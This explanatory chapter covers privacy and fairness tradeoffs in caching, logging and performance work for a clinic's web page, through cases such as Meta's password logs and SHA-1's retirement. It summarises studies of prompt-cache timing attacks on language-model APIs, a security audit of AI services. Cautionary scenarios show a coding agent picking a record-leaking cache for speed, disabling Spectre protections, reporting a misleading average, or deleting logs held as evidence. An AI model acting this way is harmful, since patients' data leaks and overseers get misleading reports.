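1. At 9:00 Anna opens her appointments. The cache has nothing under that address, so the server builds her page and the cache keeps a copy.
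2. At 9:01 Ben logs in and asks for the same address.
3. The cache finds a copy under that key and sends it, and Ben reads Anna's visits and prescriptions.

No error message appears, and a speed test with one invented patient would show a great improvement.

The agent can prevent this by adding the patient's account to the key, so that Anna's copy and Ben's copy have different labels. This reduces the number of hits, which are requests that the cache can answer from a saved copy. If 160 patients make 200 requests in an hour, and each copy lasts for the hour, a key with only the address gives one miss and 199 hits. When the key also includes the account, each patient's first request misses, which leaves 40 hits. The hit rate drops from 99.5% to 20%, so an agent that judged the two designs by load time would pick the one that leaks records. But most of those 199 hits gave a patient someone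 else's record, so the clinic shouldn't want to keep them.

Adding the user's account to the cache key may not be enough either. If a doctor opens one patient's page after another and the address stays the same, a key made of the address and the doctor's account returns the previous patient's prescriptions. The key has to contain everything the stored result depends on, which here includes the patient, the person viewing the record, and that person's permissions.

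Even with a complete cache key, someone must decide how long to keep copies. If copies last ten minutes and a doctor halves a dose at 10:00, a colleague may still see the old dose until 10:10. A shorter limit keeps the information fresher but makes the page slower for everyone, and a speed test can't determine how many seconds of waiting are worth a minute of freshness. The agent could instead delete the copy whenever the record changes, but then every part of the program that changes a record must also delete its copy.

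The patient's browser also keeps copies of the clinic's pages, and her employer's network or a company that delivers the pages may do so too. The server can send an instruction with a page that allows only the browser to store it, or that forbids storing it at all. If the patient shares a computer with her partner, even the browser's copy may let the partner see the page.

### What load times give away

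In 2000 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his student Michael Schneider showed that a cache can reveal information even when it returns the correct data.

Browsers keep copies of images and other files from the websites people visit. Suppose someone visits a sexual health clinic's website, and her browser saves the clinic's logo. If she later visits an insurer's website, its page can include the same logo, perhaps where she won't see it, and measure how long it takes to load. If it loads almost at once, her browser probably already had it, so she has probably visited the clinic's site. The insurer can infer this without seeing the contents of her cache, while the browser works as its designers intended.

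Princeton University announced that the technique was undetectable and defeated nearly all the privacy measures then available, though there was no evidence that any site was using it. Its accuracy in practice was less clear. Bihlmeyer (2000), in *Re*, a reply on the Bugtraq security mailing list, thought that the guesses should be wrong less than 10% of the time in common settings, but doubted that many companies would bother. Another contributor to the list had built a demonstration that covered about 80 well-known sites, and reported three false negatives. Somebody else tried it and got negatives for every site the first time and positives for every site the second. The second result is expected, because the test loads each file and leaves a copy in the cache.

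The cache could expose more than browsing history. Chrome for Developers' *Gaining security and privacy by partitioning the cache* describes an attack on search results. Some websites show a particular image when a search finds nothing. An outsider could make the browser run a search, then check whether that image is in the cache to learn whether a word appears in, say, a person's private messages. Sites could also store an identifying number in the cache and use it to track people who had deleted their cookies.

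### Dividing the browser's cache

Until 2020, Google's Chrome browser used a file's address as the key, the same choice the agent made carelessly. Since version 86, released that year, the key has also included the site in the address bar and the site of the frame that requests the file. A frame is a page displayed inside another page, such as an advert.

| Where the browser meets the clinic's logo | Old key | New key |
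|---|---|---|
| On the clinic's own page | logo | clinic + clinic + logo |
| On the insurer's page | logo | insurer + insurer + logo |
| In the insurer's advert on a newspaper's page | logo | newspaper + insurer + logo |

With the new key, the browser can't reuse the logo it saved from the clinic's page when it loads the insurer's page. It downloads the logo again, which takes as long as it would for someone who had never visited the clinic's page.

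The drawback is that the browser sometimes downloads a file it already has. Chrome for Developers reports that the cache miss rate rose by about 3.6% and bytes loaded from the network rose by about 4%. The time until the first text or image appears changed by only about 0.3%.

This decision is not neutral by the working test, because neither cache is better in every respect. The old one was slightly faster and the new one is more private, so someone had to decide that hiding people's browsing history was worth using 4% more data.

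### Who weighed the costs

Chrome's engineers did most of the weighing of the tradeoffs, on a public mailing list. Sharma (2019) posted the plan there in July 2019, in *Intent to Implement*, with early measurements close to the final ones. Safari had already divided its cache by site, and Firefox intended to.

The objections came mainly from people whose businesses depended on sharing. Many websites load common code and fonts from a few central services, partly in the hope that visitors already have a copy from another site. One such service had answered almost 190 billion requests that July. The operator of a smaller one feared the change would remove a large benefit of these services and asked for a way to mark files as safe to share.

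Chrome engineer Josh Karlin explained why a popular file might not stay safe. Thousands of sites may use the current version of a file, so finding it in someone's cache reveals almost nothing. Two years later, only one major site may still use that version, so finding it would show that the person has visited that site, even if the file was correctly marked as safe at the time.

Anne van Kesteren, who works on web standards, raised a more basic objection when he told a font supplier "It's not up to you to decide" whether to reveal that somebody visited a site. The supplier replied that website owners could choose whether to use a service that shared its files. Another participant asked whether the choice belonged to the user instead. That seems the better answer, since a patient visiting a clinic's website doesn't know which services it uses and can't negotiate with them. The same reasoning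 applies when a coding agent turns on some form of sharing to make a page load faster.

The engineers also checked whether the averages hid a group that fared worse. Rick Byers worried that small websites would suffer more than large ones because they might rely more on shared files, and that data from popular sites would obscure this. In June 2020 Sharma reported separate results for the most-used, middle and least-used thirds of sites. In all three, the slowdown was under 1% at most points in the distribution and no more than 0.5% at the median. Listing the people a change affects should prompt this sort of check. But because it compared groups of sites, it wouldn't show whether the extra downloads mattered more to people who pay for data by the megabyte.

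The average patient browser also benefited less from sharing than the objectors assumed. Sites often used different versions of the same code, which the old cache couldn't share. One engineer recalled that his team had once stopped saving some connection data to disk and seen no change in speed. He suggested that reading from a slow disk can take as long as asking the server.

### Why it took twenty years

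Solutions were known during the delay. Felten and Schneider had already described how to rebuild browsers to prevent most of these attacks. *Protecting Browser State from Web Privacy Attacks*, a 2006 paper by Jackson, Bortz and colleagues, presented a working Firefox add-on that kept a separate copy of a file for each site that used it. Several thousand people downloaded it, and none complained that it slowed their browser. People who install a privacy add-on may tolerate slower browsing than most, but the result should have made it harder to assume that the slowdown would be large.

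Educated Guesswork's *Understanding The Web Security Model, Part V* suggests three reasons for the delay. Advertisers could already track people with cookies, so closing a slower and less reliable route seemed hardly worthwhile. A full fix was complicated because browsers share many things besides files between sites, and separating some of them changes how websites behave. Browser makers also worried about speed. *Cache Timing Attacks Revisited*, by Bansal, Preibusch and Milic-Frayling, adds that people had long considered the threat limited because the known attacks were slow and unreliable. The paper's own attack checked 300 files a second and avoided filling the cache with its own requests, the problem that had spoiled the demonstration in 2000.

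The first reason is a judgement about what matters, and it went out of date. When people began to object to cookie tracking and browsers restricted it, the cache became a more attractive substitute for cookies. An agent that copies an old design may also copy an outdated judgement.

Chrome was still adding to its key five years later. *Intent to Ship* (Williams, 2025) describes a remaining leak in which a hostile site could make the keys match by sending the browser to another site's page and then to one of that page's files. The remedy was an extra yes-or-no entry in the key that records whether a different site started the visit. A trial on 1% of users found no significant change in speed. Even then, the component that many Android apps use to display web pages had no divided cache.

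### Caches inside the processor

A similar problem exists in hardware. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast caches because fetching it from main memory takes far longer. They also save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and the program continues as if those instructions had never run.

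However, data that the processor fetched while following the wrong guess can remain in its cache. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that trick a processor into working briefly with secret data on a wrong guess and then infer the secret from which memory locations have become fast to read. As with the erased password, the program's output is correct, but the secret leaks through the machine's state.

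Chip makers and programmers responded by preventing some guesses and by separating programs more strictly, both of which take time or memory. Programs that often call the operating system tend to slow down more than programs that mostly calculate, so the average slowdown is a poor guide to any particular server. Linux lets an administrator turn off many of these protections with a single setting, and a coding agent told to make a server faster could easily find it. Turning them off might be harmless on a machine that runs only the clinic's own trusted code, but it could expose every patient's data on a machine the clinic shares with strangers, and the agent may not know which kind of machine it is working on.

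### When the right key brings the wrong answer

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a cache of user information, which spared the server from querying its database for every request. The fault was in the code that sent requests to the cache and returned its responses. The account gives no indication that the cache keys were wrong.

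That code used a shared set of connections. Each request went out on one connection and its answer came back on the same one, which was then free for the next request. If someone cancelled a request after it was sent but before the answer arrived, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. The leftover answer was usually the wrong type of data, so the user got an error, but occasionally it was the right type, and the server accepted another person's information as valid.

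The bug became much more likely to do harm at 1 a.m. on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a surge in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed names, email addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and other payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active. OpenAI believed that very few of these people's details reached anyone else.

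Like the broken sorting routine, this was a mistake that served nobody's interests. But it's relevant to what an agent may do alone, because even if the agent's own code were perfect, a leak could come from a library it chose or from a later change elsewhere. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The clinic could do the same by storing the patient's account number in each cached copy and comparing it with the requester's before sending the page. This check takes so little time that the delay would fall below any sensible limit for differences that count.

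### Prompt caches

Services that run language models for other companies have recently gone through much of what browsers went through with caching. A model has to process the whole prompt, the text that the customer sends, before it answers. If two prompts begin with the same words, the service can save the intermediate results from the first and reuse them for the second. The second answer then starts sooner and takes less computing, and some services pass on part of the saving as a discount. But if all customers share the saved results, a fast answer may show a customer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

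Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for caches shared between users in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. In one procedure, a "victim" account sent a prompt, and an "attacker" account then sent another with the same first 95%. In the other, the attacker sent a completely new prompt. They timed 250 responses for each procedure. Without a shared cache, the two sets of times should look alike. The researchers reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

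The tests looked for caching first between two accounts belonging to one user, then between two users in one organisation, and finally between strangers. Eight of the 17 providers showed signs of caching, and seven of those shared a cache between strangers. The tests can miss caches. DeepSeek's service reported using one, but its response times showed no sign of it.

The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which should keep much of the speed because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could also delay cached answers so that they arrive no faster than new ones. This would protect customers' privacy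 and preserve the provider's savings, but customers would lose the faster answers.

A year later, some of the sharing had returned through OpenRouter, a service many customers use that passes their prompts to providers under its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None of the three shared a cache between strangers who used it directly, but all three did between customers who went through OpenRouter. At Groq, every OpenRouter test between two separate customers hit the cache, while at OpenAI only 4.8% did. The sharing disappeared when customers had OpenRouter use their own accounts with the provider.

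The providers had correctly put the customer's account in the key, but one account now covered many people who didn't know one another. Neither company could easily see the problem on its own. Fahey told OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond to the invitation he sent. The same thing could happen at the clinic if all the receptionists use one login, because a key that contains the account wouldn't distinguish between them, even if only some of them may see prescriptions.

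An eavesdropper can confirm a guess about someone else's prompt more easily than reconstruct the whole prompt. Fahey warns that an attacker might reconstruct other people's prompts piece by piece, but Gu and colleagues tried this and couldn't do it in practice, because one wrong guess ruins the rest and each attempt leaves its own copy in the cache. But if a clinic's prompts all start with the same form, followed by a patient's name, someone who already suspects that a particular person is a patient has much less to guess.

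### Questions to ask about a cache

A reviewer can check most caches with six questions:

1. What does the stored result depend on, and is all of it in the key? As a test, log in as two invented patients in turn and request the same page.
2. Who shares the cache, and does each account in the key belong to one person?
3. What could someone learn from a fast response?
4. How old can a copy get, who could an old one hurt, and what deletes it early?
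5. Which other caches along the way might keep a copy?
6. If the cache returns the wrong entry, what stops it from reaching the user?

The clinic's cache of finished pages fails the first question if its key is only the address. A shared cache for the website's logo and page layout does much better because these files are public and the same for everyone. If each new version gets a new name, nobody receives an old one. A fast response from the server shows only that somebody has opened the site recently, and the clinic can prevent even that by loading the files into the cache in advance.

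An even safer cache would have sped up the sorting routine. The agent could have made the routine convert each date from text once, instead of before every comparison, and keep the results only while it sorted that patient's visits. The key would be the text of the date, and the result depends only on that text as long as every date has the same format. No other request would use the cache. The page would load faster and would still list 28 January below 2 November.

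## Logging and data retention decisions

A log is useful only because it lasts, whereas a cache still works if it drops every copy after ten minutes. When the clinic's agent began to log requests, it chose which events to record and which details of each. By using the logging tool's defaults, it also settled who can read those records and how long they are kept. Default settings often let every developer on a project read its logs, even if only a few may open the patient database.

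### One line that records everything

Suppose the agent wants to know why some requests are slow, so it adds a line that records any request taking more than half a second:

```
if duration > 0.5 seconds:
    log("slow request", request)
```

The variable `request` holds everything the browser sent. One patient's morning might leave this in the log:

```
09:14:07  slow request
    page:      /login
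    email:     maria@example.org
    password:  tulip-1987
09:14:31  slow request
    page:      /pharmacies
    cookie:    session=8f3a61
    search:    HIV medication
    location:  51.5072, -0.1276
```

The login page is especially likely to trigger this line, because programmers deliberately make password checks slow to hinder people who guess passwords. The database stores only a scrambled form of Maria's password, but the log now contains the password as she typed it. The second entry shows what she takes and where she was. It also contains her session cookie, and anyone who copies the cookie can use her account until the session ends.

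The page still works, so no patient would notice. Some projects' instructions forbid secrets in logs, but a reviewer who searched the code for "password" wouldn't find the problem, because the new line doesn't contain that word. A better check is to log in as an invented patient with an unusual password, such as "purple-giraffe-4471", and then search every log for that password.

The agent could instead name the details it needs:

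```
log("slow request", page, duration, number_of_visits)
```

If those three details are enough to find the slow code, this version is better than the first one, because the engineers learn just as much about speed and anyone who reads the log learns much less about Maria. If they aren't enough, each further detail helps the engineers but reduces her privacy, and somebody has to weigh the two.

### How Meta logged its users' passwords

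Large companies make this mistake too. In May 2018 Twitter advised its more than 330 million users to change their passwords, because a bug had written passwords to an internal log before scrambling them. In January 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, found the same problem on a larger scale. The fullest account of Meta's case is a decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), the lead regulator for Meta's handling of personal data in the EU.

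The fault mainly affected Facebook Lite, a version of the app for older phones and slow connections. Most of its code ran on separate servers, which passed data to Facebook's main ones. The main servers had a filter that replaced passwords and other sensitive data with harmless text before logging. The Lite servers had no such filter, because the design relied on sensitive data being logged only after it reached the main servers. Code changes in November and December 2018 caused the Lite servers to log passwords directly.

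On 7 January 2019, a security engineer searching error logs for passwords found a small set of them. On 31 January, the same engineer found a much larger set, containing about 85% of the EU passwords involved. A month-long search found passwords in about 109 data tables. Most were inside longer strings of data, and the company hadn't known it was storing them.

Any employee with a business reason could open 57 of those tables. Meta told the regulator that it hadn't restricted them further because nothing suggested that they contained passwords. It acknowledged that more than 20,000 employees could have searched at least some of the data.

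The company disclosed the problem on 21 March 2019, after learning that the journalist Brian Krebs was about to publish the story. *Keeping Passwords Secure* (Canahuati, 2019) estimated that the company would have to warn hundreds of millions of people who used Facebook Lite and tens of millions who used Facebook in other ways. On Instagram, it expected to warn only tens of thousands. Four weeks later, the company raised the Instagram figure to millions.

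In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million: €75 million for inadequate security, €8 million for failing to report the larger incident within 72 hours, and €8 million for failing to document the two incidents. Meta had argued that there was no personal data breach because nobody outside the company had seen the passwords. The Commission found that Meta had lost control of data it didn't know it had, and that giving employees access to passwords they weren't supposed to see was itself an unauthorised disclosure.

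An agent could easily repeat this error. The Lite code looked like ordinary logging when read alone, and the main servers' code had a filter that worked. Only someone who knew that the Lite code ran first could see the danger. The filter also could remove only data it recognised, whereas a logging line that names the fields to record leaves out everything else, including data that nobody thought to filter.

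### What a missing log costs

Meta could investigate the incident only because it had kept separate security logs of which employees had searched which tables, in some cases as far back as 2014. Investigators used these logs to find about 118,000 searches, by around 3,850 employees, that had returned user data of any kind. They reviewed the searches by hand and reported no evidence of abuse.

According to Cyber Security Hub's *Incident Of The Week*, an anonymous insider had told Krebs that some 2,000 engineers or developers made about nine million searches for data that contained passwords. Meta called it misleading to suggest that those searches had returned the passwords themselves. Both descriptions rely on access logs, which existed for 96.4% of the data sources. Meta couldn't make the same check for the others.

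The clinic would have the same need on a smaller scale. Suppose a thief steals a receptionist's password and opens the records of 40 patients. A log of which account opened which record would let the clinic warn those 40 people. Without one, the clinic has to either frighten all its patients or leave the 40 unwarned. It also can't tell whether the thief has finished or how to stop another thief.

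Logs can also protect patients from the staff. If a man who works at the clinic's front desk looks up his ex-wife's visits, a record of who opened her file may be her only way to prove it. So more logging isn't always worse for privacy. An agent that switches off all logging "for privacy" would remove the log that exposes which pages Maria reads, but also the log that helps to protect her by recording which employees read about her.

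People also need records to contest decisions. Suppose the clinic drops patients who miss three appointments. A patient says she cancelled the third one online, but the server failed while handling her request. The log lists only successful cancellations, so it has no trace of her attempt, and the clinic would probably rely on the log. If the log had also included failed attempts, she could have kept her place.

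The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators over missing money reported by its accounting software, Horizon. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it found that in many of the cases the Post Office had never obtained the detailed transaction data that could have tested the defendants' explanations. That data generally existed, so keeping a log where only engineers will look isn't enough. The clinic should also make sure that a patient in a dispute can get the relevant part of it.

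### What the law requires

Two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favour smaller logs. *Data minimisation* allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. *Storage limitation* allows it to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The UK kept both principles after leaving the EU.

Neither principle sets a number of days, so keeping the log for 90 days isn't automatically lawful or unlawful. The clinic has to explain what it needs the log for and why that takes 90 days, and the tool's default setting isn't a reason. But the GDPR also requires organisations to keep data secure, report breaches promptly and document them, which Meta failed to do. An organisation with no record of who opened what will struggle to do any of these.

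The EU AI Act requires record-keeping more directly, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems behave. Companies that supply the systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute notes that the same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems.

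None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Steptoe advises organisations to use the extra time to prepare.

The Act's logging rules wouldn't cover the clinic's appointments page, because being written by an agent doesn't make it an AI system. They would cover a system used by a hospital in the EU to rank emergency patients by urgency. Once the rules apply, an agent that kept the logging tool's 90-day default for that system would normally be choosing too short a retention period.

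The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The six-month minimum doesn't apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 also requires a log of events, so the system doesn't have to keep a copy of everything that passes through it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. It doesn't have to include inputs that matched nobody. A designer who picks the fields carefully can often satisfy both laws, but still has to decide how long to keep the log.

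### Why no retention period is best

If a website has a million users a day, a log that goes back 30 days holds 30 million user-days (one user's activity on one day), and one that goes back 365 days holds 365 million. Anyone who steals the longer log gets about twelve times as much data.

If engineers discover an intrusion 60 days after it began, they need the log entries from the first day to learn how the intruder got in. With a 30-day log, those entries have already been deleted.

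| Log kept for | User-days stored | Intrusion found after 20 days | Found after 60 days | Found after 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | Complete record | First 30 days missing | First 170 days missing |
| 90 days | 90 million | Complete record | Complete record | First 110 days missing |
| 365 days | 365 million | Complete record | Complete record | Complete record |

A 90-day log holds a quarter of the data in a 365-day log and is just as useful for investigating an intrusion found after 60 days. But engineers sometimes take longer than 90 days to find intruders. If they never did, the shorter period would be better for privacy, cost and security. In 2018, Marriott discovered that intruders had been in the reservation system of its Starwood hotels since 2014, so even a year of logs wouldn't have reached back to the start.

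No retention period can be best for every interest. Extending the period by a day stores another million user-days of logs, which costs more and is worse for privacy, but it also lets engineers trace an intrusion they would otherwise have discovered a day too late. This is true of any period, as long as intrusions can go unnoticed that long. So the choice of a retention period fails the working test.

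The trade-off can be written as a rule, much like the one for locking accounts. Let n be the number of users per day, a the harm of storing one more user-day, and b the harm of an intrusion that nobody can trace to its start. Let p be the probability that the extra day of logs makes the difference between tracing an intrusion and failing to. The extra day is worth keeping when

p × b > n × a

An agent can count n and perhaps estimate p from reports of past break-ins. But a and b are value judgements, as is how bad a lockout or a break-in would be. Even treating a as a fixed number favours long logs. One day's entry might show that a patient opened a page about fertility treatment, while a year of entries could show when she started treatment, how often she came, and when she stopped.

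The clinic could instead keep different logs for different lengths of time. It could delete the details of patients' page views after two weeks, and keep a record of logins and of staff opening patient files for a year, with only two people able to read it. This would protect patients much better than keeping everything for a year, and the clinic could still see which accounts an intruder had used. But after two weeks, nobody could see which pages the intruder had opened from a patient's account. If the clinic checked for strange logins every morning, it would need old entries less often.

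### When a court overrides the retention period

An organisation may have to keep data for longer than its published retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations joined the case. They wanted to search users' conversations for copied journalism, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it.

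In January 2025 Ona Wang, the judge supervising the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said it would do so without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. This could happen if people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall tended to delete the conversation afterwards.

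OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. Lightcap (2025) wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the company was storing the chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also warned that keeping deleted chats longer would create new data breach risks.

The two sides agreed in October 2025 to end the arrangement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save new deletions as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to websites listed by the news organisations. So if a person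 in Ohio deleted a conversation in June 2025, OpenAI could still hold it long after the 30 days were up.

The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy. The copyright case was still waiting for a ruling in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

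Lightcap wrote that the order didn't affect businesses using a version of OpenAI's service that never stores their prompts or the answers, because there was nothing to keep. A short retention period protects people only while the organisation is free to delete the data, but a court can't order it to preserve details it never recorded. The clinic therefore has a reason to decide which fields it needs before it debates how many days to keep them.

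Deleting logs too early can be just as serious. Suppose a patient is suing the clinic over the wrong dose of blood thinner, and the clinic's lawyer has told the staff to keep every record from that week. A developer who hasn't heard about this asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent finds 40 gigabytes of old logs that no program uses. The agent couldn't learn from the code that the logs are evidence, and if it deletes them and their backups, nobody can recover them.

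## Performance and compatibility decisions

The developer asked the clinic's agent only for speed. Even if the agent leaves the logs and the cache alone, it may still have to weigh people's interests, because load times vary between visits and a change can shorten some waits while lengthening others.

### What "faster" measures

Suppose 90% of patients load the appointments page in 1.0 second. The other 10%, who have weak phone signals, take 11.0 seconds. The mean is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 11.0 = 2.0 seconds. The agent then makes the page fetch more data in advance. This speeds up loading on good connections but clogs weak ones, so the two groups now wait 0.5 and 11.5 seconds. The mean falls to 1.6 seconds, so the agent can truthfully report a 20% improvement, even though the patients who already waited longest now wait longer.

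Engineers often prefer percentiles to means. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of visits finish, and the median is the 50th percentile.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Median | 1.0 second | 0.5 seconds |
| 90th percentile | 1.0 second | 0.5 seconds |
| 95th percentile | 11.0 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Worst case | 11.0 seconds | 11.5 seconds |

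The 90th percentile halves because it excludes the slowest tenth. The same change would count as a failure instead of a success if it were judged by the 95th percentile.

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing whose waiting counts. In the mean, every second has equal weight. Among 100 patients, 90 save half a second each and the 10 slow patients lose half a second each, so the group gains 45 seconds and loses 5. If the clinic counts a slow patient's second as w ordinary seconds, the change is worthwhile only when 45 > 5w, or w < 9. There are too few slow patients to affect the median. The worst case is only the longest wait, which a single patient in a railway tunnel can determine.

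These measures also don't show whether the same patients have the slow visits each time. It is a nuisance if every patient has one slow visit in ten, but if one patient in ten has a slow visit every time, those patients may stop using the page.

An improvement can even make the average loading time worse. Chris Zacharias, a former YouTube engineer, wrote in 2012 that he had cut a video page from 1.2 megabytes to under 100 kilobytes, and that the average loading time then went up. People with very slow connections, who had previously given up on the page, were now using it, and their long loading times raised the average. The clinic's two-second timeout, by contrast, improved the average by turning away patients whose pages loaded slowly.

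### Retiring SHA-1

The clinic's agent dropped old browsers to save some download time. Around 2015, the engineers who set the web's security rules had a much better reason to stop supporting old devices, but they still disagreed about whether to do it.

A browser checks that it has reached the real clinic by examining the site's certificate, a file signed by a company called a certificate authority. The authority signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. For years, most authorities computed it with a method called SHA-1. An attacker who can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, can get the authority to sign the harmless one and then attach its signature to the other, which might impersonate a bank. Researchers had already done this in 2008 with an older method, MD5, which browser makers didn't drop completely until 2013.

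By 2015 a collision in SHA-1 looked affordable. That October, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin announced in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* that they had broken its central component in ten days on 64 graphics processors. They projected that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, and urged the industry not to extend the use of SHA-1.

Waiting for everyone to move voluntarily was unlikely to work. *Intent to Deprecate*, Chrome's announcement of its plan, argued that certificate authorities would keep using SHA-1 for as long as browsers supported it, because any authority that refused to issue such certificates would lose customers to competitors. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, had therefore banned new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016. Sites were to use SHA-256, a stronger method, instead.

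But some older devices couldn't handle SHA-256, and their owners would see an error page instead of the site. Facebook said 3 to 7% of browsers lacked support, disproportionately in developing countries, according to The Register's *Facebook wants a kinder, gentler end for SHA-1* (2015). Prince's *SHA-1 Deprecation* reports that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tested connections to its network and found that 1.69% of browsers lacked support. With about 2.2 billion visitors a month, he calculated that this meant more than 37 million people.

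The share of browsers lacking support varied widely by country. It was 0.74% in the United States, compared with 6.08% in China, 5.39% in Cameroon and 5.25% in Yemen. Prince, who runs Cloudflare, pointed out that the worst-affected countries were largely among the poorest, most repressive and most war-torn, so the people losing encryption were often those who needed it most. Upgrading could also be difficult. When Mozilla moved its website to the new certificates, Firefox downloads dropped because people with old browsers could no longer reach the site to download a newer one.

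Cloudflare and Facebook already sent SHA-256 certificates to browsers that appeared to support them and SHA-1 certificates to older ones. To continue this after the deadline, they asked the forum to create a "Legacy Verified" certificate, which authorities would issue only to organisations that could show they did the same. The amended proposal, which Twitter's *Sunsetting SHA-1* supported, would have ended these certificates in March 2019. It also required more random serial numbers, which make forgery harder because the attacker has to predict what the authority will sign.

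Mill (2015), in *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates*, replied that the plan would expose the whole web to a continuing risk for the sake of a few companies' users. Certificate authorities would have to keep their SHA-1 equipment running and rely on their customers' promises. Cloudflare and Facebook had released or promised to release their switching code, but nobody could confirm that their servers ran it. Mill thought the companies should pay to help people upgrade, as some already paid to bring poor regions online. They could also buy SHA-1 certificates lasting up to 39 months before the deadline.

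Others doubted that so many people were stuck. Opera offered its Opera Mini browser, which runs on very limited phones and doesn't rely on them to handle certificates. Böck (2015), in *CloudFlare and Facebook propose to delay SHA1 deprecation*, noted that a service pack would solve the problem on many Windows XP computers, and that old Android phones seemed to cope better than Cloudflare had thought. Another objection was that changing the date would be unfair to those who had complied. Hallam-Baker (2015), in *LV Certificates*, wrote that many customers had switched at significant expense because of the announced date, so the forum shouldn't change it without an exceptionally good reason.

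The forum never adopted the new certificates. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented a working collision in February 2017, two years before the proposed end date. That supports Mill's view of the risk, although random serial numbers would still have been an obstacle to forging a certificate with that collision. For someone with an old phone in Yemen, a weak certificate was probably better than none, and most of the benefit of dropping weak certificates entirely went to other people.

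Some SHA-1 signatures remained in use for another decade. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) records a unanimous vote in January 2026 to end them by 15 September. Certificate authorities use intermediate certificates to vouch for other certificates, and some still had valid intermediates signed with SHA-1, which the forum had banned for new ones in 2014.

The clinic's decision about old browsers has lower stakes, but the agent can make the same mistake of relying on a global average. If 2% of the world's browsers are old, the share among the clinic's patients over 75 could easily be several times higher. The agent could also copy the fallback by sending the extra code only to browsers that need it. This would keep the download smaller for patients with new devices without cutting off patients with old ones, but the clinic would have to test and maintain two versions of the page.

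### Facebook's ad delivery

A system can also treat people unequally because it is good at achieving its goal. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. It fills each ad space through an automatic auction, in which the winner depends on the bid and on Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. This saves advertisers from paying for ads that nobody cares about.

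Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether the process favours some groups when the advertiser doesn't. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. For the main test, they advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and ran all the ads for 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy. All the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so differences in who saw them had to come from their content.

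Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience with only white people from one group of regions and only Black people from another. They could then estimate from Facebook's regional reports how many people of each race had seen an ad.

The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to 72% Black.

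Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested, rather than simply responding to who clicked. The researchers tested this with pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but still contained the image data. When they aimed these ads at all US users, the audience was about 60% men for pictures that would stereotypically interest men and about 45% men for those that would stereotypically interest women. Users couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions to them couldn't have caused the difference.

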